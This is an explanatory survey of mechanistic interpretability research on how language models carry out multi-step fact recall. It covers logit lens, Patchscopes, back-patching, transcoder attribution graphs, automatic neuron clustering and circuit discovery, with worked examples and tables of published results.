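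Even when we know what the middle answer should be, the model may not compute it, because it may have memorised a link between "Imagine" and Yoko Ono. If it does work out the performer, the result could be in any layer and at any position from "Imagine" onwards. Earlier positions can't contain it because these models pass information only forwards through the text. The result could also be in a form that looks nothing like the name the model would write.

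### Turning an activation into words

The simplest readout is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It takes an activation h from an earlier layer and multiplies it by W, the output matrix that normally turns the final residual stream into logits:

p = softmax(W h),

where softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If "John" gets a high probability at layer 20, the activation there probably encodes a John.

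The lens can miss information that an early layer stores differently from the last layer. Suppose activations have two entries, and the output directions are (0, 1) for "John" and (0.5, 0) for "the". If layer 8 stores Lennon as (3, 0), "John" gets a logit of 0 and "the" gets 1.5. If a later layer changes the activation to (0, 3), "John" gets 3 and "the" gets 0. The lens returns "John" only after the change, although both activations identify Lennon equally well. A variant called the tuned lens reduces this problem by learning a linear map from each layer to the last one. But both lenses return single tokens, and the token "John" doesn't distinguish Lennon from other people called John.

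Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, use the model itself to put an activation into words:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and save the activation at one layer and position, such as the last token of "Imagine".
2. Run it on a second prompt that describes several things by name. One such prompt gives short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, then ends with "x".
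3. Overwrite the activation of "x" at some layer with the saved one.
4. Let the model continue. If it writes that John Lennon was an English musician, count Lennon as readable.

This method needs no training and works in early layers, where the logit lens mostly fails. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues applied it to the last word of "Alexander the Great", the descriptions changed over successive layers from Great Britain to the Great Depression to Alexander.

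However, Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the layers after the patch can add information. For example, if an activation that identifies only France replaces X in the second prompt "The capital of X is", the model could still output "Paris". Similarly, an activation that identifies only the song "Imagine" could lead the model to write that it is a song by John Lennon. One check would be to read the same position in "The length of Imagine is", which can be completed without identifying Lennon. If Lennon is just as readable there, the readout may reflect only what the model associates with the song.

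### Lennon first, then Ono

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) used Patchscopes to look for the middle answer in six models. They built 82,020 two-step questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and chose two groups of questions for each model. In one group, the model answered the full question correctly and gave the correct middle answer when asked for it. In the other, it answered each step correctly on its own but got the full question wrong. Each group contained 172 to 656 questions.

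They saved activations from every layer at two positions, the last token of the song title and the last token of the prompt, "is". Each saved activation went into every layer of the second prompt, with three continuations per patch, and one continuation with the right name was enough for a success. For correctly answered questions, the table shows how often each name was readable and the average layer where it first appeared:

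| Model (number of layers) | Middle answer at "Imagine" | Middle answer at "is" | Final answer at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 56%, layer 8.9 | 41%, layer 15.3 | 73%, layer 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 49%, layer 7.7 | 34%, layer 18.2 | 71%, layer 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 46%, layer 8.9 | 37%, layer 14.3 | 74%, layer 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 63%, layer 27.1 | 46%, layer 35.2 | 86%, layer 30.7 |
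| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75%, layer 5.4 | 75%, layer 11.4 | 80%, layer 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 73%, layer 5.0 | 66%, layer 12.2 | 77%, layer 13.5 |

In every model, the middle answer became readable at "Imagine" several layers before the final answer became readable at "is". Biran and colleagues conclude that early layers find Lennon, middle layers carry the result to the end of the prompt, and later layers use it to find Ono.

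The columns for "is" fit this account less well. If information about Lennon reaches the last token and the model then looks up his wife, his name should appear there before hers. On average, it appeared after hers in three of the six models. The averages cover different sets of questions, so this doesn't refute the account, but the order is clear only when we compare different positions.

To test the middle stage, Biran and colleagues prevented the last token from attending to "Imagine" for seven layers at a time. In 78% to 97% of correctly answered questions, either this changed the answer or one of the readouts detected the middle answer (here, Lennon) at the last token. A changed answer shows that the last token depends on information from that position, but that information could be the song's identity rather than Lennon's.

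The middle answer was also readable in 41% to 78% of the questions that the models got wrong, compared with 46% to 75% of those they got right. So whether Lennon is readable is a poor predictor of whether the model will go on to find Ono. Biran and colleagues suggest that timing matters, because the name tended to appear in later layers when the model failed. But this was true of only four of the six models, and in one of those the difference was 0.2 layers.

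### Feeding a late activation back in

If the model finds Lennon too late, the remaining layers may not contain the fact about his wife, even though earlier layers do. Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching. They saved an activation from a later layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the activation at the same position in an earlier layer. The activation then passed through some of the layers a second time.

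For every model, some choice of layers corrected between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers with patches at "Imagine" and between 36% and 62% with patches at the last token. In Llama 2 13B, patches at the last token worked best when they moved an activation from the upper layers to the lower ones, as one would expect if the lower layers held the missing fact.

In these figures, a question counts as corrected if any pair of layers gives the right answer, and a model with 32 layers has 496 pairs. The figures are therefore an upper limit on what back-patching could achieve with a perfect choice of layers. The 100% success rate on questions the models already got right is unsurprising, because only one of the hundreds of patches has to leave the answer unchanged. To show that the second pass itself helps, one would need to try other changes to the activation equally often and see how many produce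 the right answer.

### Right answers without a middle step

A model could answer correctly because texts about "Imagine" often mention Yoko Ono. To filter out questions with such shortcuts, Biran and colleagues also gave each model the prompts "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is". They discarded the question if the model completed either prompt with "Yoko Ono". This removed about 10% to 14% of the questions, depending on the model.

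The filter catches only shortcuts that work without the song or without the word "performer". A model might have memorised the whole combination, treating "spouse of the performer of" as a single relation, in which case it would pass both tests without computing Lennon.

Invented facts better rule out memorized links, because no text outside the experiment can connect the first item to the last. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but could succeed when one of the facts was real. The models can therefore sometimes combine separately learned facts without writing down the middle answer, but this test doesn't show where they combine them.

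Another way to make shortcuts unlikely is to ask for an odd combination of real facts. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age when he died. Few texts are likely to connect Tesla with the answer, radon (element 86). With no written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions right, while Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%.

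### Following one link at a time

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small GPT-2-style networks from scratch on invented people and relations. The questions had up to four links, such as "Who is the instructor of the teacher of the advisor of the instructor of Jennifer?" Because they controlled every fact, they could combine probes with patches that isolate one link.

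They trained linear probes to read the person reached at each link, where guessing would be right 1% of the time. Only the last token of the prompt reliably encoded all four people. Probing only the position of the person's name, where the middle answer had seemed to appear in the large pretrained models, would have suggested that these networks skip the steps.

A probe can detect information that a network never uses, so Yao and colleagues then patched activations between questions whose chains differ at a single person. Suppose one question asks for the teacher of Jennifer's instructor. The instructor is Robert, and his teacher is William. Another question leads to William as Frank's advisor. If a patch replaces Robert with Frank, the network should look up Frank's teacher and answer incorrectly. Once the activations in both runs represent William, the same patch should not cause an error.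 The layer where the patch stops causing errors therefore shows where the network has finished using Robert.

In the network trained on four links, changing the first person had its strongest effect in layer 1 and little effect in higher layers. Changing the second person mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and changing the third and fourth mattered in later layers. This is much better evidence of an order than readouts alone, because it shows in which layers the answer depends on each person.

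The networks needed many training questions to learn this orderly process. On the larger dataset, 20,000 questions were enough for two links, but three links required 200,000 and four required 2 million. When the networks learned shorter chains first, 100,000 questions were enough for four links.

Yao and colleagues also prove that depth must eventually grow with the number of links, k. If attention doesn't depend on which person the question names, then for some sets of relations the number of layers L must satisfy

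L ≥ k / (8pdH),

where p is the number of bits per stored value, d is the length of the residual stream and H is the number of heads per layer. For the smallest GPT-2 with 16-bit values, the bound for four links is 4 / (8 × 16 × 768 × 12), or about 0.000003 layers. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why a small network handles its four links in successive layers.

### When the final answer appears first

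Large pretrained models may be less orderly. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Patchscopes to test GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on questions of up to four steps. They compared the layer where the first middle answer became readable at the subject (the equivalent of "Imagine") with the layer where the final answer became readable at the last token.

For two-step questions in Llama 3, the middle answer came at layer 4.6 on average and the final answer at layer 10.1. For four-step questions, the order was reversed, with the final answer at layer 4.2 and the first middle answer at layer 5.6. In GPT-J, the first middle answer came first on average even with four steps.

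Liu and colleagues write that they saw no inversion in two-step questions. That describes the averages, but their counts for individual questions in Llama 3 show plenty:

| Steps | Questions with both answers readable | Final answer readable first | Final answer first or in the same layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 | 37% | 43% |
| 3 | 185 | 46% | 59% |
| 4 | 116 | 70% | 80% |

Some of this may be noise, because patches from early layers can produce random text, which Liu and colleagues note may happen to name a common answer such as a country. Such accidents matter more under the rule of taking the first layer where any continuation contains the name. Liu and colleagues follow the set-up of Biran and colleagues, in which a model with 32 layers generates 96 continuations for each activation. If a country appeared by chance in 1% of them, and the continuations were independent, the chance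 of at least one false hit would be 1 − 0.99⁹⁶, or about 62%.

Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis after discarding the 90% of continuations that were least similar to the question. On four-step questions, Llama 3's final answer still came first on average, but its lead shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2 or 0.8, depending on whether the cut-off applied to the whole dataset or to each question.

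They propose that models recall several facts at once and later select the relevant ones. The final answer can then come from more than one path:

P(answer) ≈ P(steps) · P(answer | steps) + P(direct) · P(answer | direct) + other paths.

The first term covers going through the middle answers in order, and the second covers recalling the final answer straight from the wording of the question. An equation like this could describe almost any model, so evidence for it has to come from interventions. Liu and colleagues replaced activations in a normal run with those from a run with noise added to the subject. In GPT-J, early activations at the end of the prompt mattered more than those at the subject, but in Llama 3 they mattered much less. Llama 3 showed the clearest inversion yet relied less on these early activations, which suggests that its early final answer may be mostly a by-product.

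The proposal also suggests that back-patching might work by strengthening a faint early recall of Ono, rather than by giving the model more layers in which to look up Lennon's wife. The data from Biran and colleagues are compatible with this, because the right final answer was already readable at the last token in 33% to 65% of the questions that the models got wrong. Moving such an activation to an earlier layer could simply promote an answer that the model had found but did not output.

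### A readable answer that later layers can't use

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, built a case where the first step works and the second fails. They trained an eight-layer network on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities. The training data also included two-step questions, but 5% of the facts never appeared in them and occurred only on their own. The network then had to answer new questions that mixed the two kinds of fact:

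| First fact | Second fact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Used in two-step training questions | Used in two-step training questions | Perfect accuracy |
| Seen only on its own | Used in two-step training questions | Improves late in training |
| Used in two-step training questions | Seen only on its own | Near chance |
| Seen only on its own | Seen only on its own | Near chance |

The logit lens found the middle answer by layer 5. To check that the network used it, Zhang and colleagues replaced the activation encoding it with one for the same entity from an unrelated fact. Early in training, this usually made the final answer wrong. Later, the network answered correctly despite the swap, and its accuracy on new questions rose at about the same time. Replacing the activation with random noise reduced accuracy, so the answer did depend on that position.

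Zhang and colleagues trace the failures to the upper layers. When the network learns a fact in isolation, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers just convert it into an output. A linear map from layer 5 to the last layer reproduced this conversion almost perfectly for single facts, but did worse for two-step questions. The upper layers therefore never learn to look up that fact from a middle answer, no matter how clearly the lower layers encode the middle answer.

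This agrees with the original explanation for back-patching, and it could also be why models fail to combine two invented facts. If so, models should combine an invented first fact with a real second one more easily than a real first fact with an invented second one.

Part of the problem is that a network may represent the middle answer in a different format from the same entity named in a prompt. In the standard network, the activation for the middle entity at layer 5 was essentially unrelated to the activation for the same entity at layer 1 when the prompt named it, with a cosine similarity of −0.003. Zhang and colleagues then trained a network that runs the same four layers twice, which raised the similarity to 0.81. Accuracy rose to 97% when only the second fact had been seen on its own and to 84% when both had. On questions in ordinary language, accuracy was lower, at 74% to 79% and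 62% to 66% respectively.

### When no readout finds the name

Patchscopes failed to find the middle answer at "Imagine" in 25% to 54% of the questions that the six pretrained models answered correctly. The models may have used shortcuts on some of these, but Patchscopes also misses answers that are certainly there. At the last token, it failed to find the final answer in 14% to 29% of the same correctly answered questions, although the model went on to give that answer. Biran and colleagues attribute these misses to approximations in decoding.

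Any correction for the misses depends on an assumed miss rate. In Llama 3 8B, the middle answer was readable in 46% of cases and the final answer in 74%, so if both had the same miss rate, the true share for the middle answer would be about 62%. The miss rates could easily differ, though, because a final answer has to end up in a form that the output matrix can read, while a middle answer only has to be in a form that later layers can use. The middle answer may also be at a position where nobody looked, as the networks trained on invented people show. The same uncertainty applies to the birth-year questions in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, where the middle answer, the author, was sometimes undetectable.

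Swapping activations between two questions can test for a middle answer without decoding it. For example, one could replace an activation in the "Imagine" question with one from "The birthplace of the author of In His Own Write is". Lennon wrote that book, so the two questions share him but differ in both relations, in the work they name and in the final answer. If the model still answers "Yoko Ono" after the swap, but random noise at the same place changes the answer, then the activation probably represents Lennon in a form that later layers can use. If the swap changes the answer, the model may still have a middle answer at a different layer or position.

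## Tracing back from the answer through features found without labels

Swapping activations can show that a model has an intermediate answer, but only if someone already suspects what that answer is. Another approach trains a second network to find the intermediate nodes, which are features, or directions in activation space that each respond to something fairly specific. Researchers still start from the final answer. They trace it back to the features that contributed most to it, and then trace those features back in turn.

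Tracing back through features is possible because a feature provides the starting point that an internal step normally lacks. Each feature has its own direction and layer and is active at particular positions in the text. However, the features are not guaranteed to match the steps the network takes.

### Learning the features

Neurons may respond to several unrelated things because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons and so spread each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this. It turns an activation h into a much longer list of feature values f, then rebuilds h from that list. Leaving out constant terms, the two steps are

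f = ReLU(W₁h) and ĥ = W₂f,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A typical training loss is

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most features at zero on any given input. Each row of W₁ is a direction that detects one feature. Training uses no labels, so someone has to name the features afterwards, usually by reading passages that activate them strongly.

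A sparse autoencoder describes what an activation contains, but not what the next MLP block does with it. A transcoder has the same design, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input. It can therefore replace the block, computing the output from a small number of active features instead of thousands of neurons.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a variant called a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read from one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

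ŷ(layer n) = Σ W(k→n) · a(layer k), summed over all layers k up to n.

Here a(layer k) is the list of feature values at layer k, and W(k→n) converts them into a contribution to layer n. Cross-layer transcoders shorten the paths that researchers have to follow, because models often amplify the same information in successive layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version replaced these with features in layer 1.

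Training such a transcoder takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an H100 GPU for a model with 2 billion weights and 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. Their largest transcoder, for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Its reconstructions have a normalised error of 21.7%.

### From one target to the next

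Replacing every MLP block with transcoder features changes the model's behaviour. In an 18-layer research model, the most likely next token stayed the same on only 50% of test prompts. (Ameisen and colleagues had left out prompts where the model was wrong or more than 80% confident.)

They therefore build a separate, corrected replacement for each prompt. They add back whatever the transcoder got wrong as fixed "error nodes", and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values they had in the original run. The replacement then reproduces the original activations and output exactly, because the corrections force it to. The only non-linear steps left are the features' own activation thresholds. Before its threshold, the value of a feature t is a plain sum over earlier nodes s:

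value of t = Σ aₛ · w(s→t),

where aₛ is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the total weight of all direct paths from s to t. Each term in the sum is an edge of the attribution graph.

To build the graph, one starts from the logit of the output token and calculates how much each earlier node contributes. The features that contribute most become the next targets, and the process continues until it reaches the words of the prompt or an error node, which has no inputs. With invented numbers, part of a graph for the answer "Austin" might look like this:

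| Target | Contributions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Austin" | "say Austin" 3.0, Texas 1.0, Dallas 0.5, error 0.5 | 5.0 |
| "Say Austin" feature | Texas 1.8, "say a capital" 1.0, error 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Texas feature | Dallas 1.6, "state" 0.3, error 0.1 | 2.0 |

A node can matter through several paths. To get its total influence, divide each contribution by the total in its row, multiply these shares along each path, and add up the paths. Texas provides 1/5 = 0.2 of the logit directly. Through "say Austin" it provides another 3/5 × 1.8/3 = 0.36, which makes 0.56 altogether. If A is the matrix of shares (calculated from absolute values, since real contributions can be negative), the sum over paths of every length is

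A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

Ameisen and colleagues use these totals to prune the graph. Their default settings typically keep about one node in ten and one edge in 500. The pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes.

The edges use a feature's whole activation, whereas patching uses only the change between two prompts, so the graph can include steps that are the same in both prompts. The drawback is that this also clutters the graph with less useful nodes. In graphs for addition problems, for example, many nodes only indicate that the text is mathematical or that the answer should be a number.

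### Texas on the way from Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used these graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They read the texts that activate each feature and grouped features with similar roles into "supernodes". Features for Dallas activate a group for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. Both groups activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

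The grouping depends on the prompt. One of the Texas features responds to text about Texas law and government. It belongs with the others here because only the state matters for this question, but on a legal question it might belong in another group. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering the features automatically, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph's account on the original model. They suppressed one group of features at a time by setting the features to a negative multiple of their normal values. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but hardly affected the "say a capital" group, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" group made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

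They then built a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and found a group of California features where the Texas group had been. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones in the original prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

This swap test is like those in distributed alignment search, but its directions come from a transcoder trained only to reconstruct MLP outputs, not to make swaps succeed. Lindsey and colleagues also fixed the features' labels and groups before measuring any effects.

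The researchers still had some freedom in choosing the interventions. Ameisen and colleagues say that they often have to push features well beyond their normal values to change the output, and that they typically use the range of layers with the largest effect. Some of the agreement is also automatic, because the direct effect of one feature on another follows from the same fixed weights that produced the edge. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's final output as the most important evidence.

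The swap alone also wouldn't show that the model had already worked out the state. If the "California" group represented Oakland instead, later layers could still have computed Sacramento from it. BERT's perfect swap score on sentence pairs had the same weakness. The evidence that these features represent the state comes from someone's reading of the texts that activate them.

### Steps that the researchers had not expected

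Rhyming is a better test of whether the method can find an unexpected step than the Dallas question, whose intermediate step, Texas, is easy to guess. Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to choose the rhyme when it reached the end of the second line. But when they traced "rabbit" back, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had started the second line.

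To check this, they suppressed these features and activated one for "green" at each token in turn. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked features for the words.

Ameisen and colleagues found another unfamiliar step in how a model does addition. For "36+59=", one path works out the last digit and others estimate the size of the sum. The intermediate steps include "lookup table" features, such as one that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9.

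A short argument shows why the model needs something of this kind. Before its threshold, a feature that reads the two numbers separately has the value g(x) + h(y). For any four numbers,

[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)].

Suppose a feature is active when its value is positive, and we want it to detect sums of 5. It should be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so the left side is positive. At least one bracket on the right must then be positive too, so the feature is wrongly active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The network therefore can't detect a sum in a single step. It first has to detect narrower combinations, which the lookup features do.

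The interventions partly confirmed the account. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 in the last digit while keeping the sum's approximate size. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, because 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Researchers from several organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have since published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features.

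A graph traced back from an output can show only steps that affect that output. If the model works out that Dallas is a large city, but this has no effect on the logit for "Austin", the step won't appear. Finding a step that matters only for a later word requires a separate graph traced back from that word.

Freezing the attention patterns also hides how the model chooses where to attend. When a prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph similarly traced the answer "B" to the label "(B)" but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

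A trace can't continue past an error node. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't find out what had triggered the refusal. Traces also leave out inactive features by default, although a feature's inactivity can affect the answer. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about a famous person partly because features for the name suppress other features that would make it decline.

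A step that does appear may still be split among many features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders seemed to make the splitting worse. A cross-layer transcoder can also merge steps that the model takes separately. In the Copenhagen example, the ordinary transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph couldn't show this interaction.

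The edges are a reasonable but imperfect guide to the original model. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the replacement model and the original model, the effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew with each further layer, so long chains of steps are less certain than single links.

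### Grouping the nodes automatically

Grouping and naming the nodes by hand is slow, and different people might do it differently. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated both tasks in *ADAG*. Their system groups the nodes inside the network, unlike methods that group the inputs. Their experiments used MLP neurons as nodes instead of learned features, because earlier work found that neuron circuits can be about as sparse as circuits of sparse autoencoder features. The system also works with other kinds of node.

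Each neuron gets an attribution profile made up of two lists. If m is the neuron's activation, xᵢ is the embedding of input token i (the list of numbers that represents it), and zⱼ is the logit of one of the most likely outputs, the entries are

input attribution to token i = xᵢ · ∂m/∂xᵢ

contribution to output j = m · ∂zⱼ/∂m.

To compare two neurons on a prompt, the system calculates the cosine similarity A of their input lists and the similarity C of their output lists. It sets negative values to zero and combines the two as

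S = 2AC / (A + C).

If A is 0.9 and C is 0.6, S is 0.72. If one neuron promotes the words that the other suppresses, C is negative and S is zero, however similar their inputs are. The system then averages S over the prompts where both neurons appear.

Spectral clustering turns these similarities into groups. It treats the neurons as a network whose links have strength S and computes the matrix

L = I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2),

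where D is a diagonal matrix with each neuron's total similarity to the others. The eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues change little between strongly linked neurons. They can therefore serve as coordinates that place similar neurons close together, and a standard algorithm, k-means, divides the points into k groups. The researcher still has to choose k.

With 64 groups, almost no pairs of neurons in the same group had entirely opposite effects on the outputs, compared with 10.3% of pairs when k-means ran directly on the profiles. But the groups were not sharply separated. Their silhouette score, which measures how much closer neurons are to their own group than to others on a scale from −1 to 1, was only 0.19.

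Finally, language models write descriptions of each group. Another language model, the simulator, predicts the group's profile from the description, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual profiles. On eight groups that people had assembled for the Dallas question, the automatic descriptions scored 0.77 for inputs and 0.81 for outputs, while a human expert's descriptions scored 0.78 and 0.65. The comparison favours the automatic system, which could submit the best of 20 descriptions. For outputs, the model that wrote the automatic descriptions also made the predictions.

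### Dallas and Texas in one group

Arora and colleagues ran the whole system on questions about state capitals in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then set each group's neurons to zero. For the Dallas question, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Most groups had little effect, but these three stood out:

| Group set to zero | Probability of "Austin" | Most likely alternative |
|---|---|---|
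| "Capital city first token" | Not in the top five | Texas, 93.4% |
| "Dallas Texas" | 52.7% | Oklahoma, 22.1% |
| "Not southern capitals" | 98.4% | Texas, 1.2% |

Arora and colleagues conclude that the system reproduced the earlier manual analysis without human involvement. The result for the first group fits this conclusion well, since without that group the model names the state instead of the capital. But the manual analysis had separate groups for Dallas and Texas, and the automatic one merged them, so its graph can't show the step from the city to the state.

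The profiles may be the cause, because successive links in a chain can have nearly the same profile, much as they can have the same attribution score. For example, neurons for Dallas and neurons for Texas both depend on the word "Dallas", and both promote "Austin". Comparing the direct connections between the neurons might help to separate them.

The effect also varied between states. When the answer was "Sacramento", removing the "Los Angeles California" group left that answer with a probability of 89.1%, only slightly less than after most other removals.

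### Labels that don't predict the effect

Arora and colleagues also studied a prompt that makes Llama 3.1 8B Instruct give dangerous medical advice. The user complains about "ridiculous" advice, has five pills left, has forgotten which to take next and is in a hurry. In one response, the model recommends taking all five at once. They traced 150 variants of the prompt, divided the neurons into 20 groups, and generated 50 responses to the original prompt for each intervention. Without any intervention, a judge model rated 28% of the responses harmful. These are the results for five groups:

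| Label | Correlation with harmful advice across variants | Harmful when set to zero | Harmful when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 0.24 | 56% | 38% |

The first two groups behave consistently. Variants that rely more on "pills safety redirect" produce harmful advice less often, and removing that group makes such advice more frequent. The "ridiculous" group has the opposite effect. Responses were incoherent 21% of the time when the first group was removed and 13% when the second was doubled, compared with 5% normally.

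Removing any of the other three groups had the opposite effect to what the correlation suggests. "Medication safety deflection" sounds like a safeguard, but the model gave no harmful advice without it. Removing "urgent medication reminders" also eliminated harmful advice, and Arora and colleagues suggest that this group is responsible for following instructions in general. So the system can find groups of neurons that control an answer, but its labels don't reliably describe what those groups do. Someone has to intervene on each group and interpret the result to learn what it does.

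People also mislabel features. When Ameisen and colleagues relied only on example texts, they thought the lookup feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" detected sums ending in 5. They noticed the mistake because they could check the feature on every two-digit addition problem, but most topics don't allow such a complete check.

### A failed attempt on GPT-2 Small

David, a researcher on the forum LessWrong, reports an attempt to explain ordinary predictions of GPT-2 Small using features from sparse autoencoders. The project reimplemented an algorithm from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). The algorithm scores each feature by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the next-token loss, and uses further gradients to estimate the edges between features. The effect of feature A on feature C may include the path through feature B, so the algorithm subtracts that part to avoid counting it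 twice.

David argues that if a circuit explains a prediction, the last feature before the output should make sense on its own. These were the highest-scoring features for five prompts:

| Prompt | Model's top prediction | What the feature promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright (C | ")", 82% | Closing parentheses and forms of "be" |
| The biggest name in basketball is Michael | "Jordan", 81% | Surnames of various Michaels |
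| Make America Great | "Again", 95% | Capitalised transition words |
| To be or not to be, that is the | "question", 6% | "Question" |
| Good morning starshine, the Earth says | "hello", 9% | Computer code |

David counts the first and fourth as matches. Even for those two, tracing further back didn't help. Of the three strongest upstream features for each prompt, two had no clear meaning and one promoted casual exclamations. Two of the three were the same for both prompts, so they can hardly explain why the model chose a parenthesis for one and "question" for the other.

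David thinks the problem is that each sparse autoencoder approximates the model at a single point, and that these local approximations can't be joined into a full explanation. On this view, Anthropic's graphs work because their features span many layers. Comparisons by Ameisen and colleagues give this some support. On one example prompt, they could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to the words of the prompt with a cross-layer transcoder, but only 37% with single-layer transcoders. In both cases, the rest came from error nodes.

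However, *ADAG* used individual neurons, which each belong to one layer, and still found groups that changed the answer to the Dallas question, so features that span layers may help without being essential. The failure could also have happened because GPT-2 Small is a much weaker model than Claude 3.5 Haiku, or because David's project used autoencoders where Anthropic used transcoders. Comparing single-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same five prompts in GPT-2 Small would test the diagnosis more directly. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* can build graphs from both kinds of transcoder if someone has trained them for the model.

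## Grouping examples by the mechanism they use

The graph for the Dallas question explains the model's answer to a single prompt. Most circuits instead come from averaging attribution scores over many examples of a task, which can blend several mechanisms into one circuit. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) test whether this happens and try grouping the examples before averaging.

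### One faithful circuit from two tasks

Rai and colleagues first deliberately mixed four unrelated tasks. One was addition, with prompts such as "10 + 50 =". Another was entity binding, where a prompt might say that the medicine is in box D and the rose is in box C, then ask what box D contains. The other two were IOI and sequence completion (continuing a repeating list of names).

For each pair of tasks, they searched for a circuit three times, using 600 examples of one task, 600 of the other, or 300 of each. They scored edges by attribution patching with integrated gradients and kept the top 5%. These are the faithfulness scores for addition and entity binding in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

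| Examples used to find the circuit | Addition | Entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

A negative score means the circuit does worse than ablating everything. The single-task circuits are nearly useless on each other's task, but the mixed circuit matches or beats both of them on their own tasks, so a reader could not tell from its scores that it came from two tasks.

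Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% are only in the addition circuit, 55% are only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% are in neither. The mixed circuit therefore looks like a combination of the two circuits rather than a new mechanism that handles both tasks. All three circuits are the same size, so the mixed one contains only 43% of the addition circuit's edges, yet it scores just as well on addition. More than half of the addition circuit's edges were evidently unnecessary, which left room for a second mechanism.

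With integrated gradients, the same thing happened in all ten combinations of model and task pair that Rai and colleagues tested, and every mixed circuit scored at least 0.46 on both of its tasks. With plain attribution patching, it happened in seven of nine combinations. One exception was addition with entity binding, where the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on entity binding, so it mostly captured addition. Rai and colleagues therefore claim only that a faithful circuit can mix mechanisms.

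### Variants of the same task

Researchers are unlikely to mix the addition and boxes tasks by accident, but a single task might also involve several mechanisms. To test this, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of the four tasks. Some IOI prompts, for example, have three people instead of two, or "Person X" and "Person Y" instead of names. They then found a circuit for each variant and tested it on variants that differed in only one respect.

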